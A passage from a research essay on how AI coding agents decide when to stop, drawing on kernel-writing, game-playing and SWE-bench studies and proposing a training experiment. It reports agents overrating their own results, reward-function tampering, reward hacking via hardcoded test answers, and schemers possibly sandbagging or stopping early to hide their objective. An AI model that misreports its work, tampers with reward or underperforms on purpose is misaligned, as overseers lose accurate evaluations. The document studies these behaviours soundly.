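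On a wider set of tasks without time limits, Sol expected its successful runs to take about ten times as long as they did, so it does not seem to have intended to work briefly. It may have stopped because it thought there was nothing left to fix. When asked afterward to rate its work on ProgramBench, it gave itself scores in the mid-90s for several runs that had scored below 50%. Opus 5 usually underrated its work, often by more than 10 points. That would fit its longer runs, but a comparison of two models cannot establish a connection between self-rating and run length.

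### When better work earns only a little more

An agent may also settle for a barely acceptable solution because a better one adds little to its reward. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, trained language models to write graphics-processor kernels. The model gets a working reference program and three turns to write and improve a faster version. During training, the share of kernels that were correct and at least as fast as the reference kept rising, but the share that were at least 1.2 times as fast leveled off after about 100 steps. In one example, the model wrote a kernel for a simple summation and left the rest of the computation unchanged.

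A reward maximizer might well do this too, although the researchers call it lazy optimization, which makes it sound like satisficing. An incorrect kernel scored 0, and a correct one scored 1 plus its speedup, with the speedup capped at 3. A trivial kernel that only matched the reference's speed scored 2.0, and one 1.2 times as fast scored 2.2. In this range the graded reward is nearly binary, because most of it comes from being correct.

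A deeper rewrite is also more likely to contain a mistake. If a trivial kernel is certain to earn 2.0, a rewrite that would earn 2.2 if it worked is worthwhile only when its risk of failure is below 1 − 2.0/2.2, or about 9%. The table gives the corresponding limits for larger speedups. Its last column uses a revised reward that the researchers introduced later.

| Speedup if the rewrite works | Original reward | Highest acceptable risk of failure | Highest acceptable risk under the revised reward |
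|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.2 | 9% | 35% |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 33% | 48% |
| 3 or more | 4.0 | 50% | 59% |

These limits apply to a single turn. Training summed the rewards from all three turns, so a model that had a trivial kernel after its first turn could try a rewrite on the second and return to the trivial kernel on the third if the rewrite failed. If a rewrite to 1.2 times the speed works with probability p, the expected reward over the last two turns is 2 + 2.4p. Keeping the trivial kernel for both turns gives 4.0, so the rewrite has the higher expected reward only if p is above 5/6. If the reward had depended only on the best of the three kernels, the rewrite would have been worth trying at any chance of success.

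The learning algorithm also does little to favor the faster kernel, because it compares each attempt with the average of its group. Suppose that of 16 one-turn attempts, eight fail, seven produce trivial kernels that only match the reference's speed, and one produces a kernel 1.2 times as fast. Each trivial kernel has an advantage of about 1.05, and the faster one has an advantage of about 1.27. The update therefore reinforces each of the seven trivial kernels almost as strongly as the single faster one.

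Liu and colleagues first suspected that training was unstable, because the software that generated the attempts and the software that updated the model assigned slightly different probabilities to the same text. Discarding attempts where the difference was too large made training steadier, but it did not raise the limit on how many kernels ran at least 1.2 times as fast.

They then added a term to the reward for correct kernels, equal to the share of total GPU running time used by the model's own kernels. This share was 0.014% in an example of lazy optimization and 86.15% in an example where the model had combined several operations. With those values, a trivial kernel still earns about 2.0, but a kernel 1.2 times as fast earns about 3.06, which is why the model can accept much more risk in the last column of the table. The researchers also dropped from training every attempt with a share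 below 30% and some with a share between 30% and 40%.

Together, these two changes substantially raised the share of kernels with a speedup of at least 1.2 times. On the middle level of KernelBench, a kernel-writing benchmark, the smaller of the two final models reached that speedup in 20.0% of attempts, up from 5.6% before reinforcement learning. Only part of that gain came from the change in reward, but training could evidently improve the model beyond the earlier plateau. It is less clear whether the lazy model could already have written the faster kernels, since training under a different reward also teaches new skills.

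The experiment provides no direct evidence about when an agent chooses to stop, because the researchers fixed the number of turns. It does show that better work can score higher even when the incentive to do it is weak. The incentive may also be weak on a benchmark where correctness accounts for most of the score.

### Stopping after a certain length or after success

In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) studied how agents stop when nobody tells them how long to work. The agent writes a program that plays a game, such as the strategy games StarCraft II and Civilization or an unpublished dungeon game. It starts with a description of the game, an interface for playing it and an empty file. It can run any number of trial games, and when it stops, the researchers score the program in the file on games the agent has not seen. They also saved the intermediate versions of the program and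 later scored many of them.

In 91% of the sessions on the dungeon game, the agent's own tests never showed that it had solved the task. Such sessions tended to end after the agent had processed a certain amount of text, which depended mostly on the model. The typical amount ranged from about 102,000 tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5 to about 1.3 million for GPT-5.6 Sol. For six of the seven models that played several games, the median amount differed by no more than about 15% between games, although individual sessions varied two- to threefold.

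Stopping after a similar amount of text in every game looks more like a habit than like satisficing or maximizing, since the work needed to reach an aspiration level and the value of further work should both depend on the game. Huang and Xiao call this amount of text an "effective transcript budget", but they use it to predict when sessions end and do not claim to have found a mechanism inside the model.

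Such a habit may not carry over to other kinds of tasks. Sol had the largest effective budget in these games, yet it stopped much sooner than Opus 5 on ProgramBench. This comparison is rough, since tokens and minutes are not directly comparable.

GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, ended 14 sessions on its own, all after its own tests had shown success, and never stopped right after a failed test. Its programs won 470 of 480 hidden dungeon games, so a maximizer would have had little left to gain there. There was more left to gain on the highest StarCraft II difficulty, where the programs from its three sessions won 16, 12 and 5 of their 16 hidden games.

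For StarCraft II, the researchers counted a task as solved in the agent's own tests once those tests included several full-game wins in a row. Such a streak is weak evidence of a high win rate, because a program that wins three-quarters of its games has a 42% chance of winning any three in a row. An agent that stops after the streak might accept a 75% win rate, or it might aim to win every game and have concluded that it already does.

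### Going on after success

Some agents keep working long after they have succeeded, even when no better result is possible. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved an agent's patch after each step on SWE-bench tasks and later ran each one against the benchmark's hidden tests. In successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, the median share of steps that came after the first passing patch was 36% for GPT-6 Luna, 54% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 60% for the openly available Laguna-XS.2.

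The agents used about half to two-thirds of these steps to run tests, write new ones or build the project. Most agents rarely changed the source code again, but when they did, they sometimes broke it. Depending on the model and benchmark, 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a passing patch ended with a failing one.

This may look like the behavior of an agent that can never have enough, but with hidden tests the agents did not know when they had succeeded. If they had always submitted their first patch, they would have solved far fewer tasks. The following table covers only runs that produced a passing patch at some point, since the others would have failed anyway:

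| Model and benchmark | First patch passes | Submitted patch passes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 82% | 99% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 66% | 92% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 70% | 95% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 48% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Verified | 80% | 96% |
| Seed-OSS, Pro | 38% | 96% |

Continuing after the first patch therefore gained at least 16 percentage points in every setting, after subtracting the runs in which the agent broke a working patch. A reward maximizer would also have continued, though perhaps not for as long. Cim and colleagues did not measure how confident the agents were at each step, so it's hard to say how much of the checking was excessive.

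Under graded scoring, too, continuing to work can make the result worse if only the final version counts. After about 12 minutes, Astra had written a StarCraft II program that would have won all 16 hidden games, but the program it left in the file at the end won only 12. With 16 games, part of that difference could be luck. *Dr. Kernel* provides more systematic evidence. When the larger of its models had more turns than in training, the last kernel was at least 1.2 times as fast as the reference in 31.6% of attempts, while the best kernel from each attempt reached that speed in 47.8%. The model often replaced a fast kernel with a slower or broken one.

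A long session is not good evidence of progress either. One session with Sol on an easy Civilization setting ran for about 190 hours and 50,000 tool calls until someone stopped it. Its program won none of its 16 hidden games, while two other sessions with the same model and setting produced programs that won 12 and 16.

### Why an agent might stop early

If an agent stops early even though better work would score higher, the harness may be responsible. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang et al., 2026) describes a system for writing fast kernels in which the same model, Claude Opus 5.5, plays two roles. As a "child" agent, it gets an existing kernel and one idea to try, and it normally stops at its first correct kernel because the harness allows only one correct result per session. As a "controller", it reads the record of all correct kernels so far and starts new child agents until time runs out.

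The harness determined when both the child session and the controller stopped, so the experiment does not show when Opus 5.5 would have stopped if it had been free to choose. Someone who saw only a child session might take the model for a satisficer. The controller's work alone might suggest that no result would ever satisfy the model, since on one problem it kept going as the best kernel rose from 6.25 to 27.36 times the speed of the benchmark's baseline.

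The same search shows how an agent might stop too soon by misjudging its prospects. Of the 270 steps that led to the fastest kernel, 76 brought no improvement or made it slower. One redesign cut the speedup from 9.71 to 1.52, but two steps later the search reached 13.97. An agent that gave up after one failed redesign would have missed this gain, even if it wanted the fastest possible kernel. The system also kept every correct kernel, so a failed redesign didn't lose earlier progress. And the reward had no low cap, whereas with a cap of 3 on the speedup, as in *Dr. Kernel*, speedups of 9.71 and 27.36 would have earned the same reward.

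An agent may also stop because it can no longer improve its work. In Huang and Xiao's dungeon game, the strongest models reached 90% of their final score within the first 25% to 40% of a session. By the last third, their programs won almost no games that earlier versions had not already won. Progress eventually stopped in sessions that ran far beyond the usual length, so an agent that stops once its progress has leveled off gives up very little.

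This does not hold for every task. On StarCraft II levels at the edge of a model's ability, long sessions kept adding wins. The kernel search by Qu and colleagues is an intermediate case. Depending on the group of problems, 73% to 85% of the improvement came in the first 15% of the time, but the small later gains decided many rankings.

A plateau can also reflect missing knowledge. The kernel-writing model trained by Fu and colleagues gets relevant optimization techniques from a library in its prompt. When the researchers left these techniques out, its results dropped sharply, especially on difficult tasks. Without them, a model might stop at a slower kernel because it doesn't know how to write a faster one.

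The evidence is strongest for the explanation that agents misjudge the quality of their work. In Huang and Xiao's study, agents made a final claim about their program's success rate in 21 cases, and in 18 of them the claim was higher than the program's score on hidden games. In 65 of the 91 dungeon-game sessions that the agent ended itself, its last test included only games it had already tried, so the test could provide little new information.

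To test whether this mattered, the researchers paused sessions partway through and continued each in two copies. One copy kept testing its program on the same games, and the other got fresh ones. The task, the instructions and the time limit were identical. With Claude Fable 5, nine of the twelve pairs ran to completion, and in all nine the copy with fresh games produced the better program, by 12.4 percentage points on average. So the copies with the old games had stopped below what the model could achieve, and the difference cannot be due to their instructions or their harness.

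The effect did not appear in every model. Opus 5 showed no clear improvement, but most of its programs already won all 80 hidden games when the session split. Sonnet 5's results were inconclusive, and some of its copies never used the tests they were offered.

Even Fable 5's result is compatible with both satisficing and maximizing. Fresh games gave the agent a more accurate, and probably less favorable, estimate of its program's performance, and either kind of agent might respond by continuing to work. The experiment shows that the agents' beliefs affected their final work, but it does not show what the agents wanted.

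The remaining explanation is a habit learned from training on binary reward. An agent that learned to submit once its work seemed to pass could keep doing so where better work would score higher. The similar session lengths across games are consistent with a learned habit, but a length penalty or demonstrations of a certain length could also have produced them. The runs examined by Cim and colleagues are also evidence against a simple version of this explanation. Binary reward is common in training on tasks like these, yet the agents did not submit as soon as they had a passing patch, so at most they had learned to submit when they were confident enough.

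Some evidence suggests that the reward used in training affects how good an agent's work becomes. AutoTriton, an earlier kernel-writing model trained only for correctness, wrote kernels at least as fast as the reference in 30.6% of attempts on the middle level of KernelBench, but at least 1.2 times as fast in only 9.2%. Liu and colleagues trained a larger model with a reward that included speed, and it achieved 49.2% and 25.6%. So about half of its kernels that were at least as fast as the reference were also at least 1.2 times as fast, compared with less than a third of AutoTriton's. But the two models differed in many other ways, and neither chose when to stop. A more direct test would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, one with binary reward and one with graded reward, and then let both decide when to stop on new tasks where better work scores higher.

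## What stopping behavior can show about an agent's objective

An early stop is evidence of satisficing only if satisficers are more likely than maximizers to stop there. Under Bayes' rule, an observer multiplies the prior odds that the agent is a satisficer by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a satisficer would stop at that point divided by the probability that a maximizer would.

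Suppose an observer thinks an agent is equally likely to be a satisficer or a maximizer. If both kinds are certain to stop at their first success, the likelihood ratio is 1, so seeing the agent stop there leaves the odds even. Both kinds are certain to stop there when reward is binary and each further step carries a penalty.

Graded reward with no penalty for further attempts should separate satisficers from maximizers. Suppose 90% of satisficers and 5% of maximizers would stop at the first acceptable solution. The likelihood ratio is then 18, so if the two kinds were equally likely beforehand, an agent that stops is about 95% likely to be a satisficer. But the 5% figure assumes that maximizers nearly always do what their objective requires. Some may stop out of habit or because they cannot do any better. If such cases raise the share of maximizers that stop to 30%, the ratio falls to 3 and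 the probability to 75%.

The starting odds matter too. If an observer initially thought that only one agent in ten was a satisficer, seeing this agent stop would raise the probability that it is one to 67% with a ratio of 18, but only to 25% with a ratio of 3. With the lower ratio, the agent is still probably a maximizer.

Watching the same agent stop again may add very little evidence, because stopping can be a lasting habit. If 90% of satisficers and 30% of maximizers always stop, and the rest never do, one stop moves even odds to 3 to 1 in favor of satisficing, and nine more stops leave them there. If the ten stops were independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, the odds would be 59,049 to 1.

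A different kind of test is more useful, such as one that changes how early the first success comes. An agent that habitually stops after a certain amount of text would stop at about the same length either way, while a satisficer would stop at the success. Suppose that, among agents that stopped in the original test, all the satisficers but only a tenth of the maximizers would also stop at their first success in the new one. If the odds that an agent is a satisficer were 3 to 1 after the original test, a second stop raises them to 30 to 1, or a probability of about 97%.

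### Inferring costs from stops in different environments

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's rewards or costs from its behavior. Researchers often assume the agent is optimal and ask only what it is optimizing. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first test whether an agent's stopping behavior is consistent with optimizing anything.

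Their agent is unsure about some fact, such as whether a patch works. At each step it can make another noisy observation, which has a cost, or stop and choose a final action. The stopping cost depends on the true state and on that action, so submitting a faulty patch might have a higher stopping cost than submitting a working one. An observer watches the agent in several environments that differ only in their stopping costs. The observer knows the initial probability of each state and how often the agent takes each final action in each state, but not what the agent saw or how long it worked.

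Let μₘ be the agent's strategy in environment m, sₘ the stopping costs there, and J the expected total cost, including the cost of continuing. The observer looks for stopping costs that satisfy

J(μₘ, sₘ) ≤ J(μₙ, sₘ) for every pair of environments m and n.

The agent's strategy in each environment must have a cost no higher than its strategies from the other environments would have there. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy give inequalities that the observer can check by computer. If no costs satisfy the inequalities, the agent is not an optimal stopper in this sense. If some costs do, the agent's observed choices are consistent with optimal stopping.

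The earlier example of checking a patch shows why the answer is a range of costs. The patch starts with an 80% chance of passing, and each round of checking finds an existing fault half the time. In environment A, the agent checks once and submits, so it fails 10% of the time. In environment B, it submits after three clean rounds or after fixing a fault, so it fails 2.5% of the time and checks 2.75 times on average. Let each round cost 1 and let a failure cost F. (Here the observer also knows the average number of rounds, as in a special case that Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy analyze.) The strategy from A is at least as cheap as the one from B if

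0.1F + 1 ≤ 0.025F + 2.75,

which is true when F is at most about 23.3. The agent's behavior is therefore consistent with optimal stopping if a failure costs at most 23.3 in A and at least 23.3 in B. Costs of 5 and 30 explain it exactly as well as costs of 20 and 1,000. More environments would narrow the range, but the method doesn't generally yield a unique answer.

An agent can also fail the test. If it had checked three times on average in B and still failed 12% of the time, its strategy from A would have used fewer checks and failed less often. Its behavior in B would then not be optimal for any positive penalty on failure.

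With only one environment, the condition compares a strategy with itself, so it always holds. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy therefore require at least two environments with different stopping costs. For the same reason, an observer can learn little about an agent's objective from a single stop on a single benchmark.

Several kinds of agent that are not maximizers would also pass the test. A satisficer that wanted to be 85% sure in A and 96% sure in B would check exactly as the agent in the example does. An agent that followed the same habit in every environment would satisfy every inequality as a tie, and its costs could be almost anything. The test also compares only strategies the agent has used, so the observer will not notice if a much better one exists that the agent never used in any environment.

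A neural network may not resemble the agent the theory assumes. That agent knows the initial probabilities and how reliable its observations are, and it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The reliability of its observations and the penalty for making them are the same in every environment. A coding agent may instead treat repeated runs of the same tests as independent evidence, or overestimate its success, as most agents did in Huang and Xiao's games. Warning it that failure carries a high penalty might change how it tests its work, not just for how long. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy allow for a somewhat suboptimal strategy, but an observer would still have to model the agent's mistaken beliefs.

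The method can also need a lot of data. In one simulation, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy used 100 environments and ten million trials to estimate the costs of errors to within about 4%. They reached this accuracy by trying different settings of the estimator and comparing the results with the true costs, which an observer of a real agent would not know.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) describes Afriat's theorem, which economists use to test whether a buyer's purchases at different prices are consistent with maximizing a utility function. The theorem assumes that the buyer always wants more. Without some such assumption, any purchases would pass the test, because a constant utility function rates them all equally. But we can't assume that an agent always wants more when we are trying to find out whether it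 is satisficing. A satisficer's payoff is constant above its aspiration level, so any choice among acceptable solutions maximizes it.

Krishnamurthy also considers how a radar might hide its utility function from an observer who is probing it. Similarly, a capable agent that knew it was being tested could stop early to hide its objective.

### Which quantity the agent maximizes

Even if a test showed that an agent does not maximize a graded score, the agent could still be maximizing something else. If it learned from binary reward to produce passing solutions, it may treat a solution of quality 0.7 as a complete success and submit it.

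*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes goals as target states, which an agent acts to bring about, from goals as success metrics. It adds that if an agent stops learning when training ends, it only chooses actions from then on. For a coding agent, the training reward would be the metric, and "the tests pass" could be a learned target state. A new scoring rule at test time changes the metric but does not necessarily change the target.

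Researchers faced a similar ambiguity with CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents handle unfamiliar levels. The agent's character starts at the far left and has to avoid obstacles on its way to a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. The level ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps.

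Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on game levels with a coin at the right-hand end. An agent that played these levels well might have been trying to get the coin or merely to go right, since both objectives lead to the same behavior there. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, so they had kept their skills but used them to go right.

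An agent that simply goes right sometimes touches the coin by accident, so its raw success rate is misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that one such agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference plausibly came from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, an observer might have concluded that the agent was usually pursuing the coin. Similarly, interpreting how often an agent stops early requires knowing how often agents with the rival objective stop at the same point.

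When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere at test time. A few training tasks that give more reward for better solutions might likewise be enough to teach a coding agent to keep improving its work, although agents that read instructions could behave quite differently.

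Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows that persistence can also mislead observers about an agent's objective. An agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test this ratio was reversed. The agent still routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which earned it no extra reward and would have lowered its discounted return. It was therefore not maximizing the reward from its training, although an observer might have called it insatiable.

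Langosco and colleagues also describe how an observer could assign probabilities to an agent's possible objectives. If τ is the agent's run and R is a candidate reward function, then

P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) P(R).

To use this formula, the observer has to decide how probable a run τ would be if the agent pursued R. A common choice is to make the probability proportional to exp(R(τ)), where R(τ) is the reward for the run. The conclusion then depends heavily on the scale of the rewards.

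Suppose an agent can either stop at a quality of 0.85 or continue and reach 0.95. If it pursues success, it earns a reward of 1 either way, so it is equally likely to stop or continue. If it pursues quality, it stops with probability 1/(1 + e^0.1), or about 48%. An observer who initially considers the two objectives equally likely should therefore, after seeing the agent stop, put the probability that it pursues success at only 51%. But if the observer assumes that agents respond much more strongly to reward, and multiplies every reward by 50, an agent that pursues quality would stop less than 1% of the time, and seeing the agent stop would raise the probability that it pursues success to 99%. The observer therefore needs other evidence of how reliably agents act on their objectives.

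The conclusion also depends on which objectives are considered, because an experiment can separate only those that would lead to different behavior in it. The CoinRun agents might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than simply moving right, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favor "move right". Similarly, an agent that stops at 0.7 might be trying to pass tests, win the user's approval or keep the session short.

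### What trained agents might pursue

Researchers disagree about which objectives reinforcement learning tends to produce. They have mostly argued about reward hacking and power-seeking, but their views also have implications for stopping behavior.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that these are usually about the task. A robot rewarded for putting trash in a bin would have been attending to the trash, so training would strengthen its tendency to recognize and pick up trash. He limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behavior directly without giving it a separate model of its environment for planning.

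In a coding agent, this suggests that binary reward strengthens the tendency to submit when the work looks finished. The agent would probably still submit at that point under a graded score if the task resembled its training, because training strengthened reasoning about passing tests. An early stop would then show what the agent had learned to do, not that it had considered and rejected a higher score.

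Turner's later *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* distinguishes an agent that tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake from one that finds an unintended way to complete its task, such as writing the expected answers to unit tests directly into its code. As evidence that models rarely pursue the signal itself, Turner cites an Anthropic experiment in which an older Claude model, nudged toward changing its own reward function, did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But he acknowledges that tampering is only one way to pursue reward, and that there are no experimental data on the others. An agent that stopped or continued because it expected more reward from doing so would be pursuing reward in one of these untested ways.

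Turner also now considers it more likely than he did in 2022 that agents will pursue reward directly, partly because language models already understand the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about it. A reader suggested in a comment on the essay that agents do not seem to maximize because coding rewards are mostly pass or fail, and that they might learn to maximize from rewards with many possible values. If so, agents trained on graded reward should keep improving their work where agents trained on binary reward stop. But Turner's original account also fits this result, because graded reward would strengthen a habit of making improvements.

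The behavioral selection model (2025) concerns which patterns of thought would cause training to preserve them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes three candidates. Fitness-seekers want reward, or want to keep their influence after training. Schemers want the same influence, but as a means to some long-term goal. Kludges pursue a collection of things that correlated with reward in training, such as passing a certain kind of test. All three behave in the way training favors most, so they may be indistinguishable until the agent is in use.

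These candidates could act differently when solutions receive a graded score and extra attempts carry no penalty. A fitness-seeker should continue if it believes the score affects what it wants. A schemer would also continue if a high score served its long-term goal, but it might stop early if looking less capable served that goal better. A kludge could stop once the tests pass because that is what it has learned to look for. Stopping early would be evidence against the agent being a fitness-seeker that believes the score matters, but it would not distinguish a kludge from a schemer trying to look less capable.

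The claim that these patterns behave identically in training depends on a single behavior being favored most. With binary reward, this is often not the case, because early and late submission can earn the same reward. Fitness-seekers and kludges could then stop at different times even in training, and the reward would not eliminate either.

Other writers expect capable agents to act as maximizers. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an argument by the writer Gwern that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would show when this is true. Such an agent could arise if a network trained with a simple algorithm learned to plan for reward internally. If the agent knew that a graded score was its reward and that further attempts carried no penalty, it should keep trying. An early stop therefore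 contradicts this view only if the observer can be sure the agent knew both.

The arguments of Bostrom and Soares suggest that a capable maximizer with spare resources would keep checking its work even when no higher score was available. But this checking would not show that an agent wanted reward, because it might care about the result itself.

### A four-way training experiment

A researcher could test these ideas by training four copies of one model, two with binary reward and two with graded reward. In each pair, one copy's episodes would end automatically at the first passing solution, and the other's would continue until it submitted or ran out of attempts. All four would train on the same tasks for the same number of updates, with no penalty for length. The update rule should not divide by length either, since this can favor early submission even when the reward does not.

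Ending the episode at the first success keeps an agent from learning to improve acceptable solutions only if the environment checks every attempt immediately. Otherwise, an agent that earned graded reward could improve an acceptable solution before it was checked, and would learn something from doing so.

All four copies would then face the same new tasks under the running example's graded scheme, with a pass mark of 0.7 and 20 free attempts. They would know the rules and could submit at any time. The table shows what each copy should do after its first success under each of four simple explanations of its behavior.

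| What guides the agent | Binary reward, episode ends at success | Binary reward, episode continues | Graded reward, episode ends at success | Graded reward, episode continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score announced in the test | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| An objective learned from the training reward | Either | Either | Continues | Continues |
| A habit learned after success in training | Unclear | Either | Unclear | Continues |
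| A fixed standard of 0.7 from before this training | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops |

"Either" appears where success is worth the same whether the agent stops or continues. "Unclear" appears where the agent never had to act after succeeding during training, like the maze agent whose training runs always ended when it reached the exit.

The most informative copy is the one trained with graded reward in episodes that ended at success. Its training rewarded quality but gave it no practice in improving a passing solution. If it kept improving its work while both copies trained with binary reward stopped, that would be good evidence that graded reward had taught it to value quality, and not just to keep making attempts. If only the copy trained with graded reward and continuing episodes kept improving its work, practice after success might explain the difference.

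If both copies whose episodes continued used most of their attempts and the other two stopped, experience of working after a success would seem to matter more than the reward. The researcher would have to check that the copies were not just repeating the session length from training. New tasks in which the first success came earlier or later would show whether the copies stopped because they had succeeded or because they had made a certain number of attempts.

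If all four copies continued, they might be following the announced score, or they might have inherited the original model's habit of using its whole budget. A second test could separate these explanations by announcing binary scoring with a small penalty for each attempt. An agent that followed the score would stop at its first success, while one that habitually used its whole budget would continue.

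If all four stopped, satisficing would be only one possible explanation. The researcher could require the agents to make the remaining attempts and see whether their work improved. If it did not, they might have stopped because they could not do better. If it did, they stopped despite being able to do better, perhaps out of a habit formed before the experiment or because 0.7 met their standard. Raising the pass mark could then show whether that standard was fixed.

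The experiment also needs agents with known objectives as controls. A simple program that submits its first solution above 0.7 would show whether the test detects a satisficer, and one that uses all 20 attempts would show whether it detects a maximizer. But these programs don't make the mistakes that trained networks make, so the researcher should also include networks built to satisfice.

Such a network must have a reason not to overshoot. An agent that only has to achieve an expected quality of at least 0.7 could use every attempt and still meet its requirement. Aspiration-based designs avoid this by having the agent aim for an expected result equal to a chosen value. At each step, the agent estimates the result of each possible action. If no action would give the right value, it chooses randomly between one that would give too little and one that would give too much, with probabilities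 that make the average equal the right value.

Suppose an agent of this kind aims for an average quality of 0.8 and its first attempt produces a solution of 0.7. Submitting now yields 0.7, and using the other 19 attempts yields about 0.95 on average. The agent should continue with probability 0.4, since 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.8. It would use its whole budget on about four in ten such tasks, so the researcher could not recognize it from one run. Early versions that learned with neural networks showed promise on bandit problems but did worse in more complex environments, so the researcher would first have to check that the controls achieve their target averages.

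The observer could also use controls to estimate the probabilities that had to be assumed at the start. Better instructions, and tasks where the agents have clear room to improve, might reduce the share of maximizers that stop early, which would make stopping stronger evidence of satisficing. The researcher would need to train several copies under each condition, because repeated runs of one network cannot show how much training varies by chance.

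Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Langosco and colleagues changed the training environments and then tested what their agents pursued, but in their CoinRun training, reaching the coin always ended the level. In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu and colleagues changed a graded reward but fixed the number of turns. Huang and Xiao let their agents choose when to stop, but their matched copies had the same training.
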